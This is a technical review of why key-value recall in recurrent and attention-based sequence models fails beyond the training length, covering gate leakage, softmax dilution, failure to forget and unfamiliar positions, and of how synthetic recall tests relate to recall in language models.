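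| Fail | Fail | Pass | The load may exceed the capacity, so the test is inconclusive about extrapolation |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Direct training failed, and the capacity is at least this load |

The factor should always appear with the two numbers used to calculate it. Readers also need the criterion, the first load that failed, the accuracy of every run at every load, the estimated capacity, and the sequence length and writes per key in both training and test. For a hypothetical model, the result might read: "The model was trained on 1 to 16 pairs, with each key written once. Eight of ten runs passed the 90% criterion at 16 pairs. Their median n_pass was 96 (range 48 to 128), or 6 times the training maximum. The estimated capacity of 128 pairs limits this factor to 8. All eight runs also passed with 16 pairs padded to 385 tokens."

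## Why recall survives or collapses beyond the training size

A model can recall all 16 pairs in a list correctly and still make a small internal error on each one. Training doesn't correct these errors because they never change an answer on a short list. On a longer list they add up or multiply, and recall can collapse well before the state is full. Recall can also collapse because longer lists produce positions or states that the model never processed in training.

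### A divisor that keeps counting erased keys

ARMT owes its stable overwriting in the Rewrite task partly to one term in its update. Besides its memory matrix A, the model keeps a vector z, a running sum of the keys it has written. It divides every read by the amount of the key that z contains, which turns the read into an average instead of a sum. With φ as the feature map, Rodkin and colleagues write a pair in four steps:

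v̄ = Aφ(k) / (z · φ(k))

γ = 1 − (z · φ(k)) / |φ(k)|²

A ← A + β(v − v̄)φ(k)^T

z ← z + γφ(k)

A read returns Aφ(q) / (z · φ(q)). The term γ is the correction, and leaving it out means setting γ = 1.

Suppose a model writes v₁ and then v₂ to the same key, with |φ(k)| = 1 and β = 1. After the first write, the read returns v₁ and z · φ(k) is 1. The second write correctly replaces v₁ with v₂ in the matrix. Without the correction, z includes the key twice, so the read returns v₂/2. With the correction, γ = 1 − 1 = 0 on the second write, so z doesn't change and the read returns v₂.

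After two writes, the layer reads v₂/2, which still points in the same direction as v₂, so the answer would survive. Errors start with the third write, because the layer uses the same divisor to compute how much to erase. It removes only v₂/2 and leaves the other half of v₂ in the matrix. After t writes, the latest value has a weight of 1/t and the one before it has a weight of (t − 2)/(t(t − 1)).

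| Writes to the key | Latest value, no correction | Previous value, no correction | Latest value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 31 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1 |

The last two rows match the Rewrite task at 50 and 500 pairs. At 3 writes, the latest value is twice as strong as the next strongest. At 31 writes, the two are almost equal, and if an older value was written several times, its copies together are stronger than the latest value. This would explain why ARMT performed poorly with hundreds of updates when Rodkin and colleagues removed the correction.

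The correction assumes the keys are nearly orthogonal. If a new key overlaps by 0.6 with one already stored, γ is 0.4 instead of 1, even though the new key has never been written to. The plain delta rule described at the start has no divisor, so it can't fail this way.

If a model has this fault, its accuracy in the overwriting test from the previous section falls as the number of writes per key increases, but not when the list is padded with filler that the model doesn't write to memory. The ratio (z · φ(k))/|φ(k)|² should stay near 1 after every rewrite, and if it keeps rising, the divisor is at fault.

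### Gates that leak

Stick-breaking attention, the mechanism that Brösamle trained for comparison with exact matching, goes back through the list from the most recent item. Each item takes a share g of whatever weight is left, so an item at position j gets

w_j = g_j × Π(1 − g_l), with l running over all the items after j

A match should have a gate g near 1, and every other item a gate near 0. Suppose each non-matching item takes 1% of the remaining weight. After 8 such items, 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the weight is left for the match. After 300 it is 5%, and after 4,096 it is about 10⁻¹⁸. Training on 8 pairs does little to push the gates below 1%, because losing 8% of the weight doesn't change the answer. To leave half the weight after 4,096 items, the gates would have to be about 60 times smaller.

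The match can still determine the answer with much less than half the weight, because the rest is spread over many different values. With 1% leakage per item, the match's weight falls below that of the most recent wrong item after about 460 tokens. In Brösamle's layout, that is the average distance between a pair and its question when the list has about 300 pairs. His models, trained on 8 pairs, extrapolated to a few hundred before they failed. But the 1% is assumed, so the agreement shows only that a plausible amount of leakage would be enough to cause the failure.

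His intervention is better evidence. During the test, he set every gate below 0.1 to zero in the trained models. Mean accuracy then stayed between 93% and 97% at every list length, and all three runs scored above 90% on 4,096 pairs, where all had failed before. The weights had not changed, so the small gates caused the failure, not missing information in memory. A threshold of 0.3 lowered accuracy substantially, probably because some correct matches have gates below 0.3.

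Leakage depends on how many tokens lie between a pair and its question, whatever those tokens are. Errors should therefore be most common for the pairs farthest from their questions, and filler tokens should do about as much harm as extra pairs if their gates are as large. A forget gate produces the same pattern because its factors multiply in the same way. Removing the small gates at test time distinguishes leakage from the effect of a forget gate.

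### Softmax weights that thin out

Softmax attention has a related problem, although it keeps every pair. Suppose the matching key scores Δ higher than each of the other n − 1 keys, which all score the same. The match then gets a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

If the correct item's score exceeds every other score by a margin of Δ = 4.14, softmax gives it 90% of the weight among 8 items but 1.5% among 4,096. Keeping it at 90% takes a margin of ln(9(n − 1)), or 10.5 for 4,096 items, so the margin has to grow with ln n. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also shows that a sparse alternative to softmax, which gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, can avoid this shrinkage entirely.

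#### Why the right answer can still win

A weight of 1.5% can be enough to recall the right value, because the other 98.5% is split among 4,095 values, at about 0.024% each. If the values are random vectors in 64 dimensions, the wrong ones mostly cancel when summed, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0019 to each candidate's score. The right value scores 0.015, almost eight standard deviations above zero, while the highest-scoring of 4,096 wrong candidates typically reaches less than four. This margin is wide enough that a layer whose output directly determines the answer would still be right about half the time with some 15,000 pairs.

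Trained models show some of the same tolerance. At 4,096 pairs, Brösamle's three softmax transformers put 93%, 84% and 69% of their second-layer attention on the right value, and all three answered almost perfectly. These models had trained at that size, so later parts of the network had learned to work with the weaker signal. A model tested on more pairs than it saw in training hasn't learned to do this at the larger size. Its wrong keys also don't all score the same, and the highest wrong score gets closer to the correct key's score as the list grows.

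#### When dilution does cause failure

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a language model with 600 million weights. They trained it to identify the relevant document among 256 in its context, then tested it with up to 10,000. The table shows measurements from one layer, at the point where the model selects its answer.

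| Documents | Right document's share of the layer's output | At least one head ranks it first | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The length of the output vector shrank by only 36%, so the layer kept passing on a strong signal that came almost entirely from the wrong documents. But dilution can't explain the whole decline, because the ranking got worse too. A conventional retriever trained from the same base model, which compares the question with one vector per document and uses no softmax across documents, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% accuracy. Most of the drop therefore reflects a larger number of similar documents. Dilution could account for only the difference between 20.2% and 0.2%.

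The usual remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with ln n, which *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed. In its translation experiments the factor made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. It helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and was tested on longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adds a learned constant s, so that the factor is s ln n. The weight of the match becomes roughly

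1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

This no longer falls as n grows if sΔ is above 1. In the document test, a model with this factor answered about 17% of questions correctly at 10,000 documents. The right document got only 1.9% of the attention in the layer, up from 0.18%, which again shows that a correct answer can need very little weight. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator barely helped (2.5%), because it lowers all the weights by the same proportion.

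Scaling also works on some models trained without it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained transformers with 345 million weights on contexts of 8,192 tokens. At eight times that length, a full-attention model found a single hidden item in 1% of cases and one of several similar items in none. Lengthening its query vectors by 21% at test time raised these scores to 100% and 83%. Without scaling, the entropy of the model's attention rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,200. Scaling halved the rise in entropy.

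Their factor is 1 + 0.1 ln r for a context r times the training length. It adds 0.1 × Δ × ln r to a margin of Δ, but offsetting dilution requires adding ln r. The two are equal only when Δ = 10, so a head with a margin of 5 gets half the required increase. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scale for all heads isn't enough. For a given margin, a factor that doesn't depend on length can offset only a fixed increase in length. For example, multiplying a margin of 4.14 by 1.5 offsets an eightfold increase. In an ablation, *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) found limited extrapolation without scaling, a fair improvement with a constant factor of 1.5, and the best results with a logarithmic factor.

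In dilution, the match still has the highest score, but its weight shrinks. Entropy alone is a poor test for this. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse designs, HiLS and NSA, that attend to a fixed number of text blocks, and the entropy of both hardly changed with length. But at 65,536 tokens, HiLS ranked the right block first in at least one layer in 98% of cases, while NSA did so in 10%, down from 29% at the training length. Sharper attention can't fix a wrong ranking, because it adds weight to the wrong item.

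### When training never required forgetting

A fixed-state model that reads far more text than it did in training has to forget some of it. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba-2 often doesn't. Models trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens could retrieve a five-digit number from anywhere in a text of that length, but beyond 16,000 tokens most of them did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was close to the end. A model that forgot only its oldest input would still have recalled recent tokens, so the old input must have been interfering with the new.

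The forget factors support this. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads examined kept more than 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 others. At that rate, about 98% would remain after 65,000 tokens, and information from all the tokens in between would be added to it.

Chen and colleagues then made the model forget, without retraining it, by multiplying every forget factor by 0.9999 and weakening each new write by a quarter. The multiplier limits the total weight of past tokens to about that of 10,000 tokens, close to what the model had handled in training. Performance improved on long texts but worsened somewhat on short ones. Subtracting the contribution of all tokens before a sliding window also helped.

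Their explanation is that the state was too large for the training length. If everything in a training text fits in the state, the model can reach a low loss without learning to forget. Consistent with this, a model trained on 512-token texts could retrieve numbers from longer texts early in training, but gradually lost this ability as its recall within 512 tokens improved. The training length at which forgetting appeared also grew linearly with the state's size, by about 5,000 tokens for every million numbers in the state.

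Under that relation, training large states would take a lot of compute, but later work suggests that long training texts aren't necessary. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) took Mamba-2 models trained on 2,048 tokens and trained them for another 500 steps at the same length, about 0.1% of the original training. The only change was that most sequences started from the state left by a different sequence instead of an empty one. The models could then handle 128,000 tokens without the usual rise in prediction error. The linear relation that Chen and colleagues measured therefore describes ordinary training from an empty state and isn't a fixed requirement of the architecture.

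Learning to forget only partly solves the problem in a recall test, because the test may still query the old pairs. If a model fails to recall even the last few pairs of a long list, but recalls them when the tester deletes the beginning of the list, it had failed to forget the earlier pairs.

### States and positions never met in training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose a broader explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. A recurrent layer computes its output from the current token and the state. Training on short sequences that start from an empty state covers only some of the states that long sequences produce, so the model isn't trained to handle the others. To test this, they trained for 100 steps with each of four ways to start a sequence, then measured prediction error on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

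| Starting state in training | 370 million weights | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slight improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Still fails |
| Final state of a different sequence | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

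Results improve as the starting states get closer to real ones. The results in the third and fourth rows are about equal, so the benefit comes from the states and not from learning to follow one long text.

Large values in the state do not cause the failure either. In one model, the spread of the values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. After the extra training, the state was larger at almost every position, yet the model worked because the state no longer changed much after the training length. This fits the account by Chen and colleagues, since the retrained models also depended less on their earliest tokens. The two papers differ mainly on what training must provide.

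Low prediction error doesn't guarantee recall, because a model could achieve it by using only the last 2,048 tokens. On a copying task with training strings of 50 to 100 tokens, starting from used states raised accuracy on 300-token strings from 27% to 47%. Making the states familiar therefore solved only part of the problem, since more than half of the tokens were still wrong. Results were far better when the model had little to store. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token sequences with matched noise, a model with 780 million weights retrieved a five-digit number from 256,000 tokens without error.

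To detect the problem, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare the model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the most recent part. They call the difference between the two sets of probabilities effective remembrance, and it measures how much the omitted beginning affects the output. Tokens from thousands of positions back should have little effect in ordinary text, but they had a large effect in the models that failed.

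Transformers can lose recall beyond the training length because their position codes take unfamiliar values. Rotary codes turn each query and key by an angle that grows with position, at a different speed for each pair of dimensions. In the models of Hu and colleagues, the slowest pair turns by about 63 degrees over the 8,192 tokens of training and by 125 degrees over twice that length, so the second half of that range never occurred in training. Retrieval scores for single and multiple hidden items were 99% to 100% at the training length but zero at 16,384 tokens. YaRN, a method that slows the rotation to fit the familiar range, restored them to 99% and 93%, respectively, without retraining. YaRN also sharpens attention, so part of the gain may come from countering dilution.

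Leaving out position codes doesn't always help, because a model can learn positions without them. Hu and colleagues tracked one such model during training. As with Mamba-2, further training improved recall inside the training range but nearly eliminated it outside. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the model's average score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,192 tokens and fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Over the same period, small classifiers could read absolute positions from its internal vectors more and more accurately.

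*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that generalization to longer sequences can depend heavily on the input format. The task is to track five coloured balls through a series of swaps, which tests updating more than storage. With one token per swap and training on 2 to 10 swaps, a recurrent transformer solved 90.6% of examples with 11 to 19 swaps if it had no position codes, and 18.0% if it had absolute position codes. When each swap was a short sentence, the model without position codes couldn't learn the task, while the model with them learned it perfectly but scored 0.3% on the longer examples. Recall tests with multi-token keys may face the same conflict, because a model needs some information about order to read the keys, but position codes may hurt its recall on longer inputs.

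A tester can check whether unfamiliar positions cause recall to fail by moving the whole list to later positions while keeping the pairs and their spacing the same. If the model's position encoding depends only on relative distance, the tester has to widen the gap between the list and the questions instead. A sharp drop in recall just past the training length, even when the model has few pairs to store, suggests that unfamiliar positions are the cause.

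### Telling a full memory from a procedure that breaks

Three kinds of experiment distinguish these faults from a lack of storage capacity, which makes stored pairs interfere with each other. The table lists the expected result of each experiment.

| Cause | Train at the larger size | Enlarge the state, same training lists | Change the suspected part at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | The recalled count stays near its limit | The count rises with the state | Little or no gain |
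| Divisor counts erased keys | Better up to the new number of writes | No gain | Reads recover if z counts each current key once |
| Leaking gates or diluted weights | Recall returns | Not applicable if the model already stores every pair | Zeroing small gates or scaling queries restores recall |
| Failure to forget | Recent pairs return | No gain, possibly worse | Stronger forgetting restores recent pairs |
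| Unfamiliar states or positions | Recall returns | No gain, possibly worse | Familiar positions restore recall; states usually need brief retraining |

Retraining gives the clearest positive result, because success at the same state size shows that the state had enough capacity. The 100-step experiments show that retraining can be short. Failure is inconclusive, as it is for any training run.

Enlarging the state can help distinguish two of the explanations. If recall fails because the memory is full, it should improve in proportion to the state size. But a model that never learned to forget may do worse, because a larger state makes it even easier to keep everything during training. Chen and colleagues found that larger models extrapolated worse after the same training length, as did Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. Those models also had more weights, so a recall test should change only the state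 size.

Intervening on the suspected part takes the least work and leaves the model's weights untouched. It also has to be tested at the trained size, where it should barely change the scores. YaRN passed this check, with almost identical scores at 8,192 tokens. If recall recovers on the longer list, the information was there. A failed intervention shows much less, because other weights may depend on the part that changed. For example, when Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off forgetting in a trained layer, its copying collapsed.

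A state of 4,096 numbers should hold about 128 pairs. If a model with this state is trained on 16 pairs and fails at 64, the state is probably not full, so it makes sense to try interventions first and then brief retraining. If the model recalls about 120 pairs from a list of 256, it is already close to the expected limit, so enlarging the state is the better first experiment.

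## What the test says about language models

The number of random pairs a model can store matters for language only if it predicts how well the model recalls names, phrases and facts from earlier in a text. The evidence suggests it predicts this only loosely. Larger states improve recall in text, but ordinary training leaves much of a fixed state's capacity unused.

### Recall in ordinary text

Arora and colleagues gave the first strong reason to connect the test to language modeling. They pretrained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a large text collection called the Pile, and found that gated convolutions predicted text somewhat worse than attention did. They then looked separately at tokens that complete a two-token sequence that appeared earlier in the same context but at most 1,250 times in the training data. A typical example is a surname that follows a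 first name for the second time. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

On repeated rare phrases, a Hyena model with 158 million weights had a loss of 1.61 nats (which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2), and an attention model with 125 million weights had a loss of 0.77. Hyena was very slightly better on all other tokens. The repeated phrases make up only 6.4% of tokens, but the difference of 0.84 on them adds 0.054 to Hyena's average loss, which accounts for the entire overall gap between the models. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights predicted these tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

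Those models date from 2023. In November 2026 Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis with softmax attention and four newer fixed-state designs, all with about 340 million weights. They trained them on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Repeated rare phrases made up 1.7% of this text. The same definition gave about 4% on a subset of the Pile, so part of the difference from 6.4% comes from the choice of text and tokenizer.

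The table shows, in nats, how much higher each model's loss was than softmax attention's. The last two rows cover rare tokens at their second mention, at least 512 tokens after the first.

| Tokens | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except repeated rare phrases | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Repeated rare phrases, up to 511 tokens back | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
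| Repeated rare phrases, 512 or more tokens back | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Distant rare token after a new word | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Distant rare token after the same word as before | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

The gap is largest when the rare token follows the same token as before and its first mention is far back. This case is also the closest match to the synthetic test, with the preceding token as the key and the rare token as the value.

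Recall explains much less of the gap in average loss than it did in 2023, though. For DeltaNet, repeated rare phrases add 0.18 × 0.017 = 0.003 nats to the gap and all other tokens add 0.039, so recall accounts for about 7% of it. For gated DeltaNet, recall accounts for roughly 20%. Kimi Delta Attention has a lower average loss than softmax attention. A fixed-state model can therefore match a transformer's average loss and still be clearly worse at recall.

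Brösamle found a similar decline with distance in his own models. To measure how much each model gains from having seen a rare phrase before, he replaced the earlier occurrences with random tokens and compared the losses. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence lowered gated DeltaNet's loss by only 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats for his exact-match model, whose state can grow.

### Questions that hide the difference

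Question-answering benchmarks can miss weak recall. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 50.2% accuracy for softmax attention and 49.6% for Kimi Delta Attention. They then replaced each question with the four words just before the answer in the document. Accuracy rose to 84.0% for softmax attention but only to 70.3% for Kimi Delta Attention.

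The original questions partly test what the models learned in training. To check this, the researchers replaced the answer in each document with a random one, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". On the original questions, softmax gave the substitute 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. With the four-word prompts, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%. Without the document, the four-word prompts produced the right answer at most 7.2% of the time on any of the five datasets in this check. Similar scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that two models recall equally well.

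### Copying before and after fine-tuning

Copying a passage tests recall more directly. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave pretrained models a passage of natural text twice in a row and scored their predictions for the second copy. They used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous token at every step even if it predicted a different one. They then fine-tuned the models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

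| Training | Passage length | DeltaNet | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2,048 | 56% | 95.4% |
| Pretraining only | 4,096 | About 50% | 33% |
| Copying, up to 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Copying, up to 4,096 tokens | 8,192 | Between 62% and 99.8% | 3% |
| Copying, up to 4,096 tokens | 16,384 | 62% | Not reported |
| More copying, up to 16,384 tokens | 16,384 | 98% | Not reported |
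| More copying, up to 16,384 tokens | 32,768 | 77% | Not reported |

The 56% score before fine-tuning overstates how much DeltaNet copied, because the model predicts about half the tokens from the wording alone, without having seen the passage. With g = 0.5, the guessing correction gives (0.56 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 12%, so the first copy helped with only about 250 of the 2,048 tokens. A single layer with the same state size can learn to reproduce about 3,700 random tokens, and this model has 20 layers, so the state had enough room, but the model had not learned to use it for copying during pretraining.

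The softmax model's cache holds the whole passage, so its collapse at 8,192 tokens isn't a storage failure either. It uses rotary positions, and the passage and its copy together are twice the fine-tuning length. DeltaNet declined more gradually, but 62% at four times the length of the longest training passage would still fail a 90% criterion.

Fine-tuning DeltaNet on copying cut its accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% on text it had not just seen. The experiment is good evidence of what the state can hold, but the fine-tuned model is a poor language model.

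### Training that rewards recall

If repeated rare phrases make up only 1.7% of tokens, ordinary training does little to improve a model's performance on them. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two milder remedies during the last 20% of pretraining.

Sentence repetition copies passages averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same text. When copies make up about 10% of the tokens, the share of repeated rare phrases rises from 1.7% to 2.86%.

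Loss reweighting leaves the text alone and gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. The model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with a window of at most 512 tokens. If p_full and p_short are the two probabilities of the correct token, its weight is

w = min(p_full / p_short, 5) if p_full / p_short > e, and 1 otherwise

A token whose probability rises from 0.15 to 0.6 gets a weight of 4, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is too small to count. The token also needs at least 128 tokens of context in the short window, because otherwise almost any extra text would help. One weakness of the method is that a distant cue gets no extra weight until the model starts using it.

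The table gives the results for Kimi Delta Attention, with softmax for comparison. Document extraction means finding a stated attribute in a web page or report. Each row comes from one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

| Model and training | Increase in loss (nats) | Document extraction | Question answering | Four-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% |
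| Fivefold weight on repeated rare phrases | 0.016 | 23.6% | 31.8% | 49.5% |
| Sentence repetition, 10% | 0.012 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% |
| Sentence repetition, 58% | 0.069 | 29.7% | 28.9% | 60.6% |
| Loss reweighting | 0.033 | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| Repetition (10%) and reweighting | 0.054 | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% |
| Both, throughout training | Not reported | 48.9% | 36.2% | Not reported |
| Softmax, standard | – | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% |
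| Softmax, both | Not reported | 65.4% | 36.1% | 81.5% |

Repetition mainly helps when the prompt resembles the original wording, and reweighting helps more with ordinary questions. Together they almost double the extraction score without changing the state. They also raise the loss by 0.054 nats, which is more than the gap on ordinary tokens between softmax and any of the four fixed-state designs. Using both methods throughout training raised extraction by almost another 10 points, and it increased perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by about as much as using them only at the end.

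On distant rare phrases, these gains close the gap to a softmax model with standard training, but softmax benefits from the same methods. At 512 tokens or more, Kimi Delta Attention started 0.33 nats behind softmax and was still 0.22 behind when both models had the recall training. Across the four designs, the gap shrank by 29% to 40%. The rest of the gap could come from their fixed-size state or from how hard they are to train.

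### What a larger state adds

*Triadic Linear Attention* gives the clearest evidence that state size affects recall in text. Its gated DeltaNet language models have about 400 million weights, and adding a second key enlarges their state with almost no extra weights. The scores are averages over six recall tasks of the kind just described.

| Model | Memory | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 26.2% |
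| Twice the state | 12.6 MB | 28.4% |
| Four times the state | 25.2 MB | 31.1% |
| Eight times the state | 50.3 MB | 33.1% |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 41.6% |

In models with 1.3 billion weights, making the state eight times as large raised recall from 36.1% to 44.4%. How the state was enlarged also mattered. Larger heads, longer values or more values per key reached only 27.3% to 28.5% recall with a state four times as large, compared with 31.1% for the second key. That comparison isn't fully controlled, because two of these alternatives added so many weights that the researchers had to shrink other parts of the model.

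On synthetic pairs, doubling the size of this kind of state roughly doubles the number of pairs recalled. On text, each doubling adds two or three percentage points, and more memory alone would not close the gap to the transformer. Average input lengths in Lindqvist and Orvieto's version of these tasks range from 306 to 2,271 tokens. At those lengths the transformer's cache takes 4 to 29 MB, less than the largest fixed state, yet the transformer scores 8.5 points higher.

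Even with the smallest state, a single layer of the base model could hold about 3,600 pairs by the earlier estimate, which is more than one for every token in an average input. A larger state must therefore help partly by reducing noise or by making recall easier to learn.

Other designs let the memory grow. In *Memory Caching*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) save a copy of the recurrent state at the end of each segment of text and read from the saved copies as well as the current state. In linear attention, adding the results is equivalent to reading from one matrix of the original size, although even this version improved recurrent models in their experiments. To make the memory grow, they weight each copy by how well its segment matches the current token. This narrowed the recall gap with transformers, which remained the most accurate.

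Many models in use combine both kinds of layer. In *Triadic Linear Attention*, a model with three gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer scored 43.7% on recall, slightly higher than the pure transformer. At 64,000 tokens, it needed about a quarter of the transformer's memory.

### When higher capacity does not help

ARMT stored more pairs than its predecessor, the Recurrent Memory Transformer, in the Remember task. Rodkin and colleagues then trained both models on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using eight segments of 128 tokens. The two models predicted text about equally well when tested on up to 15 segments. The researchers attribute the similar results to the training, because ARMT tended to keep only the last segment in memory.

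This result shows that extra capacity does not necessarily improve average prediction, but it is weaker evidence about recall. Repeated rare phrases contribute so little to the average loss that even a clear improvement on them could go unnoticed, and ordinary attention within each segment already handles nearby repetitions. Separate scores for rare phrases repeated far apart would be more informative. In later work, *Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory* uses ARMT to extend the context of existing language models. It reports that the associative memory helps mainly in the middle and upper layers, so it can be left out of the others.

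Brösamle's exact-match models are a clearer example, because they scored almost perfectly on the synthetic test at 4,096 pairs. As language models, they only matched the loss of softmax transformers slightly over half their size. They recalled rare phrases less well than gated DeltaNet at short distances, though their recall declined less as the distance grew. Training one of the smaller models on five times as much text lowered its loss but worsened its recall of rare phrases at every distance. Brösamle attributes the models' shortfall against softmax transformers partly to his training method, because about 10% of the heads in the largest model never find a match.

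### Key-value tests in a prompt

One way to test a trained language model is to list key-value pairs in a prompt and ask for one of the values. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), an influential early example, varied the position of the target pair and found that models recalled pairs in the middle less well than those near the ends. The number of pairs stayed the same as the position changed, so the difference reflected how well models could access the pairs, not how many they could hold.

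RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, hides sentences in a long text, each linking a key to a value. Its multi-key tasks add similar sentences with other keys. In the hardest versions, these sentences fill the whole text, so the task resembles a recall test with unique keys. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, the fixed-state language models gave almost no correct answers on the two hardest multi-key tasks. Softmax attention scored up to 99% on one and 62% on the other when the prompt repeated the exact words before the answer.

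A full state is an unlikely explanation for many of these failures. When trained on recall throughout, Kimi Delta Attention retrieved a single hidden number in 99% of cases at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. A memory that was too small at 4,000 tokens would also be too small at 8,000. Under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens, it predicted 95% of the answer's tokens correctly at 4,000, so much of the drop came from generating the complete number without them. In Brösamle's tests, gated DeltaNet also failed to retrieve one seven-digit number, which contains only 23 bits, from long, repetitive filler.

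#### Repeated updates

Another prompt test measures how much models confuse old values with new ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts it from psychology research on proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall. The prompt gives values to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", then repeatedly changes them in random order. After each key has had 3 to 400 values, the model has to state the latest value of each.

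Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. Accuracy fell more slowly in models with more weights, and the advertised context length made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell when the researchers held prompt length constant, and telling the models to ignore the old values helped very little.

Wang and Sun interpret this as a limit on working memory. Only 46 values are current at any time, so the limit isn't on the number of pairs in the earlier sense. Each value is one of 400 words, so the complete answer takes about 46 × 8.6 ≈ 400 bits, whether the prompt contains 138 assignments or 18,400. As in the Rewrite task, more updates barely change how much the model needs to store.

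Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, separated storage from selection more directly. They gave 39 models identical lists and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer releases have replaced, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. Average accuracy was about 94% on both questions with 3 values per key, but with 300 it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

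The two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21), although a single limit on how much a model could store should have affected both similarly, since the input was the same. OpenAI's o1 had the best score for first values, 186 out of a maximum of about 188, but scored only 22 for latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, so the large imbalance isn't inevitable. When models got the latest value wrong, they usually gave an older value of the same key and almost never invented one.

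Some of the scores clearly reflect problems other than limited memory. A small Llama model gave the first value correctly in 0% of cases with 3 values per key and 76% with 300, which no memory limit could produce. The longest prompts contain 13,800 assignments, or at least 55,000 tokens if each takes four. Chattaraj and Raj mention that one of the models they compared has a 32,000-token window, so it may not have received the whole list.

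#### Why these scores don't measure state capacity

A softmax model keeps every pair that fits in its context window, so lengthening the list eventually tests the window's size instead of recall. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled every item in lists of 10 to 7,000 facts. At 8,000 facts, the prompt no longer fit in the window. The result sets a lower bound of 7,000 facts on the model's recall but doesn't show where recall would fail.

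*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) shows the same effect in an older model with 7 billion weights, whose layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The model retrieved 29 of 30 hidden numbers inside that window and none of 30 outside it, although successive layers could in principle pass information on from about 131,000 tokens back.

In hybrid models, a good score may give no information about the fixed-state layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested four hybrids on prompts containing eight pairs, and each model answered at least 99% correctly. Inside Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to retrieve the value appeared abruptly once the analysis included one softmax layer. The linear-attention layers helped to build the query, but we can't infer from the score how many pairs their states could hold, and eight pairs would be far too few to fill them.

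Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate the measurement because they can copy pairs into their own text and reread them. The state size of closed models is usually unknown, so the number of recalled pairs can't be compared with it.

The test can measure a finished language model's state only if the model has no softmax layers and its state size is known. It should use fresh random pairs and increase their number past the roughly S/32 expected of a single layer. It should also include fine-tuning on recall, ideally on a copy of the model, since DeltaNet went from barely using a 4,096-token passage to copying it almost perfectly with no change in state size.
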